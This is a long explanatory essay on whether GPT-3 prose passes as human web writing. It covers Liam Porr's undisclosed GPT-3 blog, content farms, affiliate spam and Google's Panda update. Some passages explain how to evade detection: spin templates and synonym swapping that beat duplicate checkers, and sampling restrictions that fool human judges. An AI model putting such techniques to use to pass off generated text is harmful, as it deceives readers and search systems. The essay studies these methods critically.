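# Can a GPT-3 blog post pass as ordinary web writing, and does it matter whether a person wrote it?

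## GPT-3, low-quality web writing and what it means to pass as human

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The American AI company OpenAI introduced it in May 2020. Later that year, a blog written by GPT-3 drew thousands of readers, few of whom said they noticed, and people have disagreed ever since about what that showed. Software may have learned to write like a person, or so much online prose may be formulaic that anything fluent will blend in. Much of the disagreement depends on what sort of writing the model had to blend into and what people mean by "pass".

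### What GPT-3 was

GPT-3 writes by computing how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picking one, adding it to the end of the text and repeating. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced the model, which has 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. GPT-3 learned to write largely from web pages, with about 60% of its training examples coming from Common Crawl, a public archive of periodic snapshots of the web. OpenAI filtered the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, keeping pages that resembled better-quality reference texts.

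A model like GPT-3 continues a text and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. They got news articles by putting three earlier ones before the new headline, which made another article the most likely continuation. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,400 words at once, and they found that over long passages its text lost coherence, repeated points, contradicted itself and sometimes included sentences that didn't follow from what came before.

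In *Using GPT-3 To Write A Blog Post*, Berkey (2022) generated a post with a short script, adjusting only the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The choice of topic mattered more. Berkey wanted to write about computer science, but errors of logic are hard to ignore there, so he chose "artificial intelligence and consciousness" because he thought vaguer topics work better. The resulting 350-word text gives arguments on each side and ends with a mild, middle position.

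The chat models that most people know came out of a further round of training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks, and they retrained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Hired contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked competing outputs. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then tuned GPT-3 to produce outputs that this second model scored highly. The contractors preferred the new version, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, so the prompt accounted for some of the gap.

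By late 2026 GPT-3 is obsolete. The leading models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. These abilities don't show whether their prose is also harder to recognize as machine-written than GPT-3's.

### The writing it blended into

Search engine optimisation, or SEO, is the business of getting a page to appear high in search results. Plenty of it is harmless, such as a sensible site structure or a page that loads quickly. SEO filler is text whose main purpose is to rank, with little regard for what a reader learns. Cruder versions repeat a search phrase at calculated points through the page, a trick that *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) lists as keyword stuffing. An invented specimen:

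> Wondering how to clean a blender? You're not alone. Many people want to know how to clean a blender, and knowing how to clean a blender is an important part of owning a blender.

A content farm publishes many cheap articles on subjects chosen for search or advertising demand. Demand Media, a large one based in California, used software to find phrases that people were searching for, that advertisers would pay to appear beside, and that few existing pages covered. Daniel Roth of *Wired* described an example on WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*. Proofreaders, who earned eight cents a headline, turned the pair "cake" and "butterfly" into "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating", a freelancer wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor checked it for $2.50. The finished piece cost less than $18, and the company was then publishing about 4,000 articles and videos a day.

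At those rates the writer has to be quick. One freelancer told MediaShift (2010) that he forced himself to finish at least three pieces an hour. Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter who tried the work for Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010), spent three hours on a $15 article about a medicinal plant and soon learned to choose easy topics and skimp on the research. He also took on "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies". His first draft recommended renting some ponies, and an editor sent it back because the title ruled them out. Not everyone did the job badly: Spangler also read the work of a woman who had published around 7,000 pieces, and found it concise and easy to understand. But the typical product, in another invented specimen, reads something like this:

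> How to Store a Blender in a Small Kitchen. Step 1: Measure your blender. Step 2: Find a cupboard that is larger than your blender. Step 3: Place the blender in the cupboard.

Affiliate copy consists of product reviews and "best of" lists whose publisher earns a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. The commission is the same whether or not the reviewer has ever touched the product. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, collected search results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and sorted the most prominent sites by hand. Some ran real product tests. "Review content farms" produced low-effort lists and buyer's guides in bulk, with superficial editorial content on the side. "Review spam" had no genuine editorial content at all, only product lists that looked computer-generated. The boundaries are soft. Two of the researchers, sorting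 the sites independently, disagreed in seven cases over whether a site was a farm or a magazine, and in five over whether it was a farm or spam. The style is easy to imitate:

> The BlendStar 500 is a great choice for anyone looking for a great blender. Pros: powerful, stylish. Cons: may not suit everyone. Check the latest price!

### How spinning works

Spun text is a reworded version of an existing article. Search engines penalise duplicate pages, so a spammer who wants the same article on hundreds of sites needs hundreds of versions that software won't detect as copies. People can reword the article by hand, but programs are cheaper. *DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) cites an advertisement offering to spin and post 500 articles for $5. Spammers usually post the copies to promote another site, not to attract readers to the article. The copies link to that site, and spammers believe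 search engines will count the links in its favour.

The basic tool is a template in which curly braces enclose a set of alternatives and vertical bars separate them:

`{Buy|Get|Order} the {best|top} {blender|mixer}`

The program picks one option from each set. The first slot has three options and the other two have two each, so the template yields 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sentences. Each added sentence of this kind multiplies the total by 12, so a paragraph of five has 12⁵ = 248,832 versions and a paragraph of ten has about 62 billion. Spinners can also nest one set inside another. If the first slot becomes `{Buy|Get|Order|{Pick|Snap} up}`, it has five options instead of three, and the single sentence has 20 versions.

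Software can write these templates. Zhang and colleagues bought The Best Spinner, a popular program costing $77, and extracted its synonym dictionary. It held 750,114 synonyms in 92,386 entries, or about eight per entry. The manual advised changing at least one word in four, because the common duplicate checkers compare runs of four words or more. A 100-word paragraph with 25 slots and eight options in each would have 8²⁵ versions, or about 4 × 10²².

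These numbers flatter the method. Many of the versions differ by only a word or two, and a dictionary of synonyms takes no account of context. A mixer is not a blender, so if the shop sells blenders, half of the twelve sentences above advertise the wrong appliance. Spinbot, a free online spinner, turns "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", an example that *Tortured phrases* (2021) gives in a study of odd wording in scientific journals. "Wash the jug by hand and let it dry" might come out as:

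> Launder the pitcher by palm and allow it to parch.

A spammer can accept that, as long as the duplicate checker finds no match. In one collection of pages from heavily abused wikis, 52% of the English content pages were spun.

Software was putting text on the web long before language models were good at it. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) reports that in a crawl from late 2002, one operator was behind more than a million of the roughly six million addresses in Germany's domain. A program assembled each page on the spot by stringing together grammatical German sentences at random. The paper also describes pages with fixed text around blanks that a program filled from a short word list.

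Machine-written text, in the sense that matters for GPT-3, is prose that a language model has produced from start to finish, so none of this counts. If a person writes a text and a model revises it, the result is AI-edited.

### Three senses of passing

A text can pass as human because someone skimming it never wonders where it came from. The German operator needed only this. Anyone glancing at the short summary in a list of search results would have seen ordinary, well-formed sentences. This standard is easy to meet, because nobody has asked readers whether a person wrote the text, and those who don't object may not have considered it.

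Passing as human is harder when readers are asked to judge who wrote the text. Brown and colleagues showed about 80 Americans short news articles, some by people and some by GPT-3, and asked them which were which. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who took the same quiz with articles from a deliberately bad model scored 86%, so the task itself was possible.

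Then there is passing a detector, which is software that estimates from the wording whether a text is machine-written.

A post that passes in one of these senses may fail in the others. Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, a marketing agency called Fractl published a demonstration blog generated with an earlier model, Grover. A writer at The Verge thought a post on Instagram photo filters looked legitimate at first glance, with its bland introduction and quotes from marketing people. On a closer reading, the magazines, people and filters it mentioned turned out not to exist, so the post would fool someone skimming it but not someone who had reason to check.

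Making generated text harder for people to detect can make it easier for software to detect. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, using text from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. When the model could choose each word from its whole vocabulary, human judges identified the source correctly 71% of the time and a detector 79%. When it was restricted to the 40 likeliest words at each step, the judges' accuracy fell to 64% and the detector's rose to 88%. The restriction removed the strange word choices that people notice, but left an excess of common words that people overlook and software can count. The judges were students who had worked through ten examples beforehand, and untrained online workers did about no better than chance.

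Two rates describe how well a detector works: its sensitivity, the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) warns that a false positive can seriously harm the person who wrote the text.

How far to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of texts in the collection that are machine-written. Suppose someone runs a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on 10,000 blog posts, of which 1,000 are machine-written. It flags 900 of those and 450 of the 9,000 human posts, so a third of its flags are false. If only 100 of the posts are machine-written, the same detector, with the same error rates, flags 90 of them and 495 human posts, so about 85% of its flags are false.

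People have drawn three conclusions from the 2020 blog. Some took it as proof that a machine could write like a person. Others answered that so much online prose is formulaic that passing for it proves little, and that readers should ask whether a text is any good. A third group disagrees with both and holds that it still matters whether a person, a model or both produced a text, even when the text is good.

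## The 2020 GPT-3 blog and the case that machine prose passes

Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, started the blog in July 2020 on the newsletter service Substack. He signed it "Adolos", a name he made by putting an A in front of Dolos, the Greek god of deception, according to Input's *AI is finally coming for my job*. The name means "guileless" in Greek, which Porr may or may not have intended. He believed that GPT-3 would change how people write and that nobody would accept this without proof. He created the blog as that proof, then admitted what he had done in *What does it mean when a computer can write about our problems*.

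### How Porr made the posts

OpenAI was giving only a limited group of developers access to GPT-3, and Porr wasn't among them. He found a PhD student who had access and would run requests for him but wouldn't share the access keys. Porr wrote a headline and an introduction as each prompt, sent it to the student by message, and had the student adjust the settings. GPT-3 tends to continue a self-help post when given its opening. According to The Verge's *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* (2020), Porr got a few versions, chose one and pasted it into the blog with very little editing. He told MIT Technology Review that it was "super easy, actually, which was the scary part".

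Porr chose self-help because he thought GPT-3 was good at language that stirs emotion but poor at logic, and that self-help needs more emotion than logic. The posts on the blog, which he later renamed *Nothing but Words*, include "The reading habits of successful people" and "What I learned from trying to be too productive" (Porr, 2020).

The first post was "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking". It reached first place on Hacker News, a forum where people interested in technology submit and vote on links, and collected 198 points (roughly, upvotes) and 71 comments. Porr reported more than 26,000 visitors to the blog and about 60 subscribers.

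### Where the accounts differ

Porr gave the period as two weeks, but Ben Dickson's TechTalks article, *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3*, gave it as one. Two weeks looks right, because Dickson dates the first post to mid-July and Porr was still adding self-help posts on 1 August. Dickson also reported 26,000 views, whereas Porr reported visitors. One person who opens three posts may count as one visitor but three views, so fewer than 26,000 people may have visited the blog.

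Porr contradicted himself within a single post about how many readers suspected a machine. He announced in capitals that only one person had noticed, then admitted a few paragraphs later that this was a lie. One person had written to him to ask, but a few commenters on Hacker News had also guessed, and other users had voted their comments down. One commenter called the post the work of GPT-3 "or the human equivalent" and said it had no substance. Someone replied that the remark was below the belt and asked for civility. Business Insider's *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020) nevertheless reported that people who thought the post was real had voted it up.

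Porr's description of his own part is also incomplete. In the main text of his confession, he says he wrote the title and introduction, added a photo and let GPT-3 "do the rest", and he doesn't mention choosing among versions. In a footnote, he admits making small changes to parts that "would have been dead giveaways". He corrected some simple grammar and a Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 had credited to Emerson. He made few changes, but they are the kind that matters most in an experiment on whether readers notice anything.

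Dickson suspected heavier human editing. One post contains the sentence "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another", and he argued that GPT-3 could not have known where Porr would publish its output. This is weak evidence, because Porr's introduction may have made the setting obvious, and GPT-3 had learned from many web pages, where bloggers write sentences like this. The same post also contains a mistake that a careful editor would probably have fixed. The narrator passes on a friend's story about Marine boot camp, then later describes his own time there.

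### Why the popular post was acceptable

The overthinking post abbreviates its subject to OT and gives a numbered definition of it as the effort to come up with ideas that someone else has already worked out. The post adds that this "usually results in ideas that are impractical, impossible, or even stupid".

This definition is odd when read slowly. Overthinking normally means thinking about a problem for too long, but the definition describes reinventing the wheel. The second sentence doesn't follow either, since an idea that someone has already thought through is more likely than most to be practical. But the grammar is sound, and the numbering and abbreviation suggest a writer who has worked the matter out. Readers also already know what overthinking is, and Porr's headline has just reminded them, so anyone reading at normal speed will rely on the usual meaning and not notice that the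 definition gives a different one.

The post's advice for getting into the habit of creative thinking, "the best way is to just do it", is even safer, because there is hardly anything in it that could be wrong. On Hacker News, one commenter mocked it as "such actionable advice". Another replied that it was actionable and added a useful detail that the post lacked, suggesting writing the slow solution to a programming problem first because typing it out often reveals the faster one.

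Dickson was looking for signs that a machine had written the post, but he still found that it stayed on topic and read like the work of a non-professional writer. He thought the other posts he checked were visibly worse.

### Araoz's article

In the same month Manuel Araoz, an Argentine programmer, put an article about GPT-3 on his personal site. It describes him posting the model's output on a bitcoin forum and the regulars admiring it. At the end Araoz revealed that GPT-3 had written the article, and that he had made no such posts and hadn't used the forum in years.

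Araoz disclosed more about his method than Porr did. He printed his full prompt, which consisted of his own short biography, a title, some tags and a two-sentence summary. He generated fewer than ten versions, stopped when the style somewhat matched his own, and changed only spacing and formatting. As a result, the article has more clues that a machine wrote it. One sentence introduces a table of results and another introduces screenshots, but the article contains neither. Another has OpenAI releasing GPT-3 as open source, when the company was restricting access.

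These clues didn't stop everyone. On a programmers' forum, in a thread called *OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since bitcoin* after the article, one reader quoted lines from it and answered them in turn. The reader made a quip about the summary and another about a prediction of mock news and propaganda, then quoted the revelation and wrote "Oh, well played." (Araoz had written the summary himself, so the first quip did have a human target.)

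Porr thought the revelation was what made Araoz's article interesting and that GPT-3's part of it was "just a crappy piece of writing". He considered his own blog better proof, because his readers had voted for the text without any twist to enjoy. But Araoz's design had an advantage, because everyone who finished the article learned at once who had written it and could compare this with what they had assumed. Most of Porr's readers left without telling anyone what they thought.

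### The alarmed reading

The Loop's *College kid uses AI to create fake blog* (2020) took the episode as a sign that readers could no longer tell AI text from human text, at least "if you don't look too hard", and added that most people don't look. Porr granted that his posts were sometimes illogical, repetitive and off-topic, but thought that with very minor editing "people don't stand a chance of telling the difference".

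Porr expected GPT-3 to affect jobs most. He could write five headlines and introductions in an hour and publish all the results in a day, so he thought one good writer with GPT-3 could do the work of a team. He estimated the savings for the media company BuzzFeed by assuming that it had 400 writers and that GPT-3 would make half of them 50% more productive. About 133 writers (200 / 1.5) could then do the work of those 200. At an average salary of $42,000, cutting the other 67 would save about $2.8 million a year, which Porr rounded to $3 million. He thought this estimate was conservative because his own speed at writing self-help had risen more than fivefold.

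The calculation assumes that revenue depends on the number of articles. One reader who commented on the confession objected that if publishers produce five times as many pages, those pages will compete for the same readers at advertising rates that are already low. The gain in speed is also smaller at the bottom of the market, where the content-farm freelancer of 2010 was already finishing three pieces an hour. Porr himself seems to have become less enthusiastic. By October he was promising the blog's readers an explanation of why "text digestion is so much better than text generation".

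Other writers worried more about politics. Months before GPT-3 came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that artificial personas would drown out human discussion online. In *Bots Are Destroying Political Discourse As We Know It* (2020), he judged that text generators could already fool most people most of the time.

Renée DiResta, who investigated propaganda at the Stanford Internet Observatory, made the fullest case in The Atlantic that September, in *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*. She argued that propaganda used to need people to write it. By 2016 China's paid commenters were posting an estimated 450 million comments a year, and in 2018 a South Korean operation manipulated about 20,000 comments in two days from 2,290 accounts. Producing so much text by hand is slow, so people take shortcuts that expose them. Russian military intelligence invented a freelance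 journalist called Alice Donovan, who placed several articles with the American site CounterPunch. The editors investigated and found that some of her work was plagiarised. Other invented journalists in the same network had profile photos stolen from real people.

GPT-3 removes the need to copy because every article it writes is new. An investigator who searches for an article's sentences will find no original, and a thousand comments need not share a phrase. DiResta expected groups far less sophisticated than the Russian government to be able to do this soon, with an "essentially infinite" supply of text. She also pointed out that propaganda can succeed without persuading anyone. Readers who can't tell which commenters are real may become cynical about all of them.

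This argument is harder to answer than Porr's, because the prose doesn't have to be good. DiResta used GPT-3 for passages of her own essay and found that it rambled and drifted into nonsense if it went on too long. But she thought a person could quickly polish the output and post it, and that this would be cheap enough. Picking and correcting outputs, which look like cheating in Porr's experiment, are part of the method here. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that researchers who studied GPT-3 and disinformation expected the same division of labour, with managers reviewing the system's outputs and distributing the most promising.

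Alice Donovan is an awkward example for DiResta's case. She pitched stories to CounterPunch for 18 months, and the editors started checking only after a Washington Post reporter called them about an FBI report. The plagiarism turned up afterwards. Original prose would have left investigators less evidence, but the reporter would still have called. DiResta also notes that very few articles from Donovan's network reached a mass audience, which suggests that a shortage of text wasn't what limited its reach.

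Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the risks of language model deepfakes to democracy* argues that the bottleneck for propaganda is building and maintaining the fake accounts that spread the text, which is expensive and risky. Language models make the text cheaper to produce, but that may not be the largest cost. Verified influencers and media figures spread the vast majority of misleading content around the 2020 election, so a propagandist might do better to spend the money on them.

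### What the votes and visits can show

The evidence from Porr's blog consists of votes, clicks and readers' silence about who wrote it. Dickson found 22 comment threads in the Hacker News discussion, only one of which endorsed the article's points. Most commenters compared their own experiences of being unproductive, and some debated the headline. One gave advice on overthinking but admitted to not having read the post yet. Dickson concluded that people had voted for a topic they wanted to discuss. Porr, not GPT-3, had chosen that topic and written the headline.

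That is good evidence that GPT-3's prose wasn't the reason for the votes. It is weaker evidence that the prose failed to pass, because people can disagree with a text while assuming a person wrote it, as several commenters seem to have done. One suspected that the author was a generally productive person who had hit a small problem, stopped thinking about it, and then recommended the same to people with much worse problems. Another objected that the post's account of creativity left out intuition.

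The visits are weaker evidence, because people click on a headline before they read the post. About one visitor in 430 subscribed. Dickson wanted to know how many visitors left immediately, how many came back and how the traffic divided among the posts. He suspected that nearly all of it went to the one hit. The blog's archive is consistent with this. The five posts dated from 26 July to 1 August have between one and six likes each, while the post of 3 August, "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics", has 17. Dickson also found that many of the Twitter accounts sharing the overthinking post in July were bots that repost whatever is popular on Hacker News.

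Readers' silence is ambiguous too, because someone who suspects a machine, or just finds the writing bad, has little reason to tell an anonymous blog that is a week or two old. Many readers had probably never heard of GPT-3, so they couldn't have named it as the writer.

Having a person choose among outputs further inflates the result without any change to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that one GPT-3 post in five is good enough to escape notice. Someone who publishes the first output succeeds 20% of the time. Someone who generates five and can recognise the best succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), because only one has to be good enough. With nine attempts, which is within Araoz's limit, the figure is 87%.

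Porr also didn't publish any comparable posts by a person, so nobody knows whether a human text under the same headline would have scored more or less than 198 points. Another blogger soon tried something close to the reverse, using GPT-3 to generate headlines for articles he had written himself. His earlier submissions to Hacker News had never scored more than one point. The first with a generated headline got 229, and a second got 556. This wasn't a controlled test either, but it suggests that headlines can matter a great deal on Hacker News, and a person wrote the headline in Porr's experiment.

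The blog showed that a GPT-3 text could reach the top of a technical forum without most commenters questioning who wrote it, after a person had framed it, selected it and removed the worst mistakes. It passed in the sense of going unnoticed by people who had no reason to wonder about its author.

### What a proper test would have needed

Porr could have got two continuations of each of his headlines and introductions, one from GPT-3 and one from a person who writes self-help posts. He would then have published one version of each pair, chosen at random, under equally unknown pen names. He would have needed more than one pair, because a link's success depends partly on luck and on what else people are reading that day. He would also have had to use GPT-3's first output, or else report how many outputs he threw away and select among the human drafts in the same way. If he corrected errors such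 as misattributed quotations in one set, he would have had to correct them in the other.

Dickson also asked for the randomness setting, the length of the responses and the exact introductions, so that someone else with access to GPT-3 could run the same prompts and see whether the results were as good.

Votes and visits can't show what readers believed, so someone has to ask them. It would be best to ask an open question, such as what they thought of the author, before asking whether a person wrote the text, because that second question suggests that a machine might have. OpenAI's own quiz began with the second question.

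The human posts would also show how often readers wrongly suspect a machine. After Porr confessed, one Hacker News user wondered whether he had written the overthinking post himself and was now pretending that GPT-3 had. If readers accuse human bloggers about as often as they accused Adolos, the few correct guesses on Hacker News are weak evidence that anyone could tell. At the content-farm rate of $15 an article, ten human posts would have cost $150.

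## The case that it passed because ordinary web writing is poor

Porr took the votes and visitors his blog received as a sign of how good GPT-3 was, but Dickson, in TechTalks, took them as a sign of "how poor human writing has become". He argued that people now write to suit search engines and the algorithms that rank social media posts, and that software can take over any writing shaped in this way.

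The idea is older than GPT-3. In 2017 Robin Hanson argued that a lot of human talk needs little understanding, and in 2019 Sarah Constantin argued much the same about reading.

### Writing without understanding

The economist Hanson suggested in *Better Babblers* on Overcoming Bias that we can think of writing skill as knowing which words go together. This knowledge comes in "orders". At the lowest order, a writer knows only which words are common. At the second, the writer also knows which words tend to follow a given word, at the third, which tend to follow a given pair, and so on.

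In the unfinished sentence "Rinse the jug under the", the last word alone could precede almost any noun. The last two words make "table" and "bed" decent guesses, and "rinse" makes "tap" almost certain. Someone who had never seen a blender could get this right after reading enough sentences about rinsing. If "motor base" replaces "jug", the familiar pattern still suggests "tap", but a person who knows how blenders work wouldn't write that sentence, because the base contains an electric motor that water could ruin. Hanson calls this kind of knowledge "deep" structure, and he doubts that low-order correlations can capture it.

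After eighteen years of marking essays, he believed that the median student mostly learns low-order correlations. When the right answer to an exam question differs from the one the usual phrases suggest, most students get it wrong. He noticed the same thing in small talk, inspirational speeches and public intellectuals' remarks on subjects they don't understand, and called it "babbling". Babbling carries some meaning and can comfort or entertain, but people who don't know the subject often mistake it for understanding. He expected machines to get steadily better at it.

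This is one professor's impression, not a measurement. "Low-order" is also a poor description of GPT-3, which used far more than the last few words to choose the next one. But a text can be fluent even when its writer doesn't know the subject, and Hanson's exam question is a good test of whether the writer knows it, because it covers a case where the usual phrase is wrong.

### Reading without attention

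When OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in 2019, it published a selection of the model's better samples. Constantin found that they all looked normal when she skimmed them. One resembled a press release about the discovery of a herd of unicorns. When she read it carefully, she saw that the scientist had named the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, though Ovid was a Roman poet whose name has nothing to do with horns. In the next sentence, the animals had four horns. In a fantasy story, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. In a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy, the account of how scientists had rebuilt his brain included a tissue sample from his chest.

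Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass as human with readers who took in the style and key words without checking whether one sentence followed from another. She found a sample about Spanish history obviously absurd because the subject interested her, but one about video games, which bored her, looked fine. Readers who can't follow a passage often assume that the fault is theirs and that the passage is true. Constantin suggested that they instead treat it as something they had never read.

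This differs from Dickson's argument, because someone who skims an excellent article will also miss a contradiction in it. When a text passes with skimmers, we learn something about how they read but may learn nothing about how well people write.

Both arguments apply to some of the reactions Constantin described or received. A few of her acquaintances looked for flaws in the samples and found none. One person who replied to her noticed the nonsense but attributed it to a sloppy writer. Another said he didn't expect a political acceptance speech to make much sense anyway. People who are used to bad human writing may spot every mistake and still not suspect a machine.

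### The argument in steps

The full argument is about more than one blog:

1. People produce much web prose to fill space, meaning that they want a page to exist and rank and care little about what it tells anyone.
2. Such prose serves readers badly, whoever wrote it.
3. The useful tests of a text are whether it is true, whether it is new and whether the writer knows the subject. None of them mentions whether the writer is a person or a machine.
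4. So the origin of a text matters less than its quality.

The first premise also supports the narrower claim that passing proves little about a post's quality. Suppose that 98% of good posts and 95% of filler posts go unquestioned. If a post is equally likely to be either, learning that nobody questioned it raises the chance that it is good from 50% to about 51% (98 / 193).

The Blog Herald's *AI can produce a blog post in seconds* applies the argument to commercial blogging. Publishers have long judged posts by their search ranking and whether visitors stay, and most readers want an answer to a question rather than contact with a person. The article therefore describes the panic over machine text as one about AI "doing efficiently what human content farms were doing inefficiently".

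Drozd takes the third premise further in *There is no such thing as human-generated text*. There are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible 100-word texts that use only the 1,000 most common English words. Nobody could write them all out, but the number is finite, so a list could in principle contain them all, and writing would amount to finding the right entry. A person finds it by thinking, a language model finds it by statistics, and someone with unlimited time could find it by reading down the list. Drozd concludes that once we have the right text, it doesn't matter how anyone found it, and we generally can't tell.

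That is correct about the words, but readers seldom know in advance that they have the right text. "The jug cracked after a month" is evidence about a blender if an owner wrote it, but not if a program generated it as a likely sentence for a review.

### What content farms paid for

The first premise is factual, and the best-documented case is Demand Media, the content farm that commissioned the article on cake butterflies. According to its annual report for 2011 (*Form 10-K*), the company used algorithms to find titles whose predicted financial return exceeded a minimum. It also had people check facts and references. eHow, its most successful site, had more than 3 million articles. According to MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010), the company's chief executive found that assignments chosen by algorithm could earn 4.9 times as much as editors' ideas.

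The pay was too low for writers to take much care. The novelist O'Brien, who described the work in the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010), got $15 for about 400 words. She would expect a piece to take half an hour and still be working on it two hours later, which comes to $7.50 an hour. Spangler, the former reporter who wrote about pony rides for Columbia Journalism Review, earned $360 for more than forty hours of work, or less than $9 an hour.

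CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* used Demand Media's own figures to estimate what an article brought in. Dividing $107.7 million of content revenue in 2009 by 2 million articles and videos gives about $54 each per year. The estimate is rough because the library was still growing and the revenue may include advertising on sites with no articles. If it is about right, a piece that cost $18 would earn back its direct cost in four months. The company made money when visitors saw or clicked on advertisements, so paying for a second hour of research might not have increased its income.

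The titles came from people's searches, so "to fill space" doesn't quite describe the articles. Spangler pointed out that no newspaper would have thought to assign the pony article. Many of the questions were real, but the company paid for only a quick answer. Even so, some writers served their readers well and earned good money. Hayley Harrison, the prolific freelancer whose work Spangler admired, could make $60 an hour when she pushed herself. She said she did her best on every article and would even make phone calls.

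Better answers often existed elsewhere on the web. In Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010), the venture capitalist Bo Peabody complained that Google's top result for "how to roast a chicken" was an eHow recipe that he called "absolutely useless". Bing's top result was a recipe from Epicurious, a site owned by the magazine publisher Condé Nast.

### What happened when Google changed the ranking

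In February 2011 Google released an update called Panda that lowered the ranking of sites that copied others or were of little use to readers. Google reported in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that the update noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. A query may count as affected if only a few pages moved up or down, so this doesn't mean that 11.8% of results were bad.

Google also had some evidence that readers agreed with the change. A week earlier, it had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda's designers hadn't used the extension's data, but the update dealt with 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. This supports the second premise, that such pages serve readers badly, although people who install a blocking tool are probably more annoyed than most. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language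 users worldwide and began to use some of the blocking data, which affected about another 2% of American queries.

Google's February update at first hurt competitors such as Mahalo but not eHow, according to figures from the search-analysis firm Sistrix that Weintraub (2011) cited in *Who got knocked in Google’s algorithm update?*. Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, reported that by November Demand Media's visits from search engines had fallen by 20% and eHow's page views by 12%. He blamed the February update, but given the Sistrix figures, later rounds of the update probably did more of the damage.

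The company had once offered freelancers tens of thousands of assignments a day, but they told Mangalindan that they were now seeing about 500, and sometimes as few as 150. One former newspaper editor got up at midnight to wait for new titles and claimed them without reading them.

This is some of the strongest evidence for the first premise. People presumably still wanted to know how to roast a chicken, but cheap articles no longer ranked as well, and the company stopped commissioning most of them. It said it was moving towards better work, which suggests it could have paid for better work all along.

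Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) lists 23 questions that Google's engineers asked themselves when trying to judge quality, such as whether you would trust the article, whether it contains original research and whether it has factual errors. None is about whether a machine wrote it, but several are about how the text was produced, for example whether an expert or enthusiast wrote it, how much quality control it received, and whether a large number of people mass-produced it. Google couldn't measure truth directly, so it looked for signs of expertise and care. This is a problem for the third premise, because a reader who can't check the facts may have to judge the text by whether the writer knows the subject, which is a fact about the writer.

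### Product reviews a decade later

Panda didn't end the problem. For just over a year from August 2022, Bevendorff and colleagues collected the top 20 results for each of their product queries from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. From October they did so about every two weeks. They identified affiliate links by matching link addresses to the patterns used by nine large affiliate networks. For comparison, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a simple research search engine, and examined 79 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a collection of popular web pages that ChatNoir searches. The table also shows how many of the most frequent sites they classed as review farms or spam.

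| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Review farms and spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 11 of 45 |
| Bing | 42% | 23 of 62 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 28 of 62 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 4 of 30 |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | not sorted |

Only one of the 45 sites from Google was an authentic review site that tested products. Pages near the top of the results also had more affiliate links on average, and more repetitive wording.

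The choice of topic seems to explain much of the gap between 29% and 2.35%, so the gap doesn't show that Google makes affiliate copy twelve times as common. Anyone searching for "best headphones" is asking for the kind of page that carries affiliate links, and ChatNoir returned 18% for the same queries. The rest of the gap may come from publishers tailoring their pages to Google and Bing, or from ChatNoir searching a smaller collection. According to the paper's abstract, a majority of all search results also use affiliate marketing. That may be true of the reviews alone, but the figures for all results are below half.

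Dickson's phrase "has become" implies that writing used to be better, but there is little evidence for this. Bevendorff and colleagues found somewhat less affiliate spam in Google's results at the end of their study than at the start. Updates reduced the spam for a while, but it gradually returned. Vocabulary became more repetitive in results from all the search engines. However, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, early in the study, so some of that change may reflect machine-written text rather than a decline in human writing.

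In more recent work, too, search results changed a lot but improved little overall. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a different set of queries, chosen to study when Google warns people about poor results. Only 35.7% of the pages Google returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared for it in March 2024. Yet three broad ranking updates and two spam updates during the study seem to have had no large effect on average site quality.

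Publishers now write for AI systems as well as people. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network that produces promotional text for these systems to find and use when they answer questions. This text can influence the answers even if no person reads it, whereas search spam had to persuade a person to visit a page.

### Filler in many languages

Some filler reaches far more readers through translation. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) searched 32 Common Crawl snapshots for sentences that were translations of one another and grouped the matches, which came to 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. The latest snapshot was from February 2020, before GPT-3 came out.

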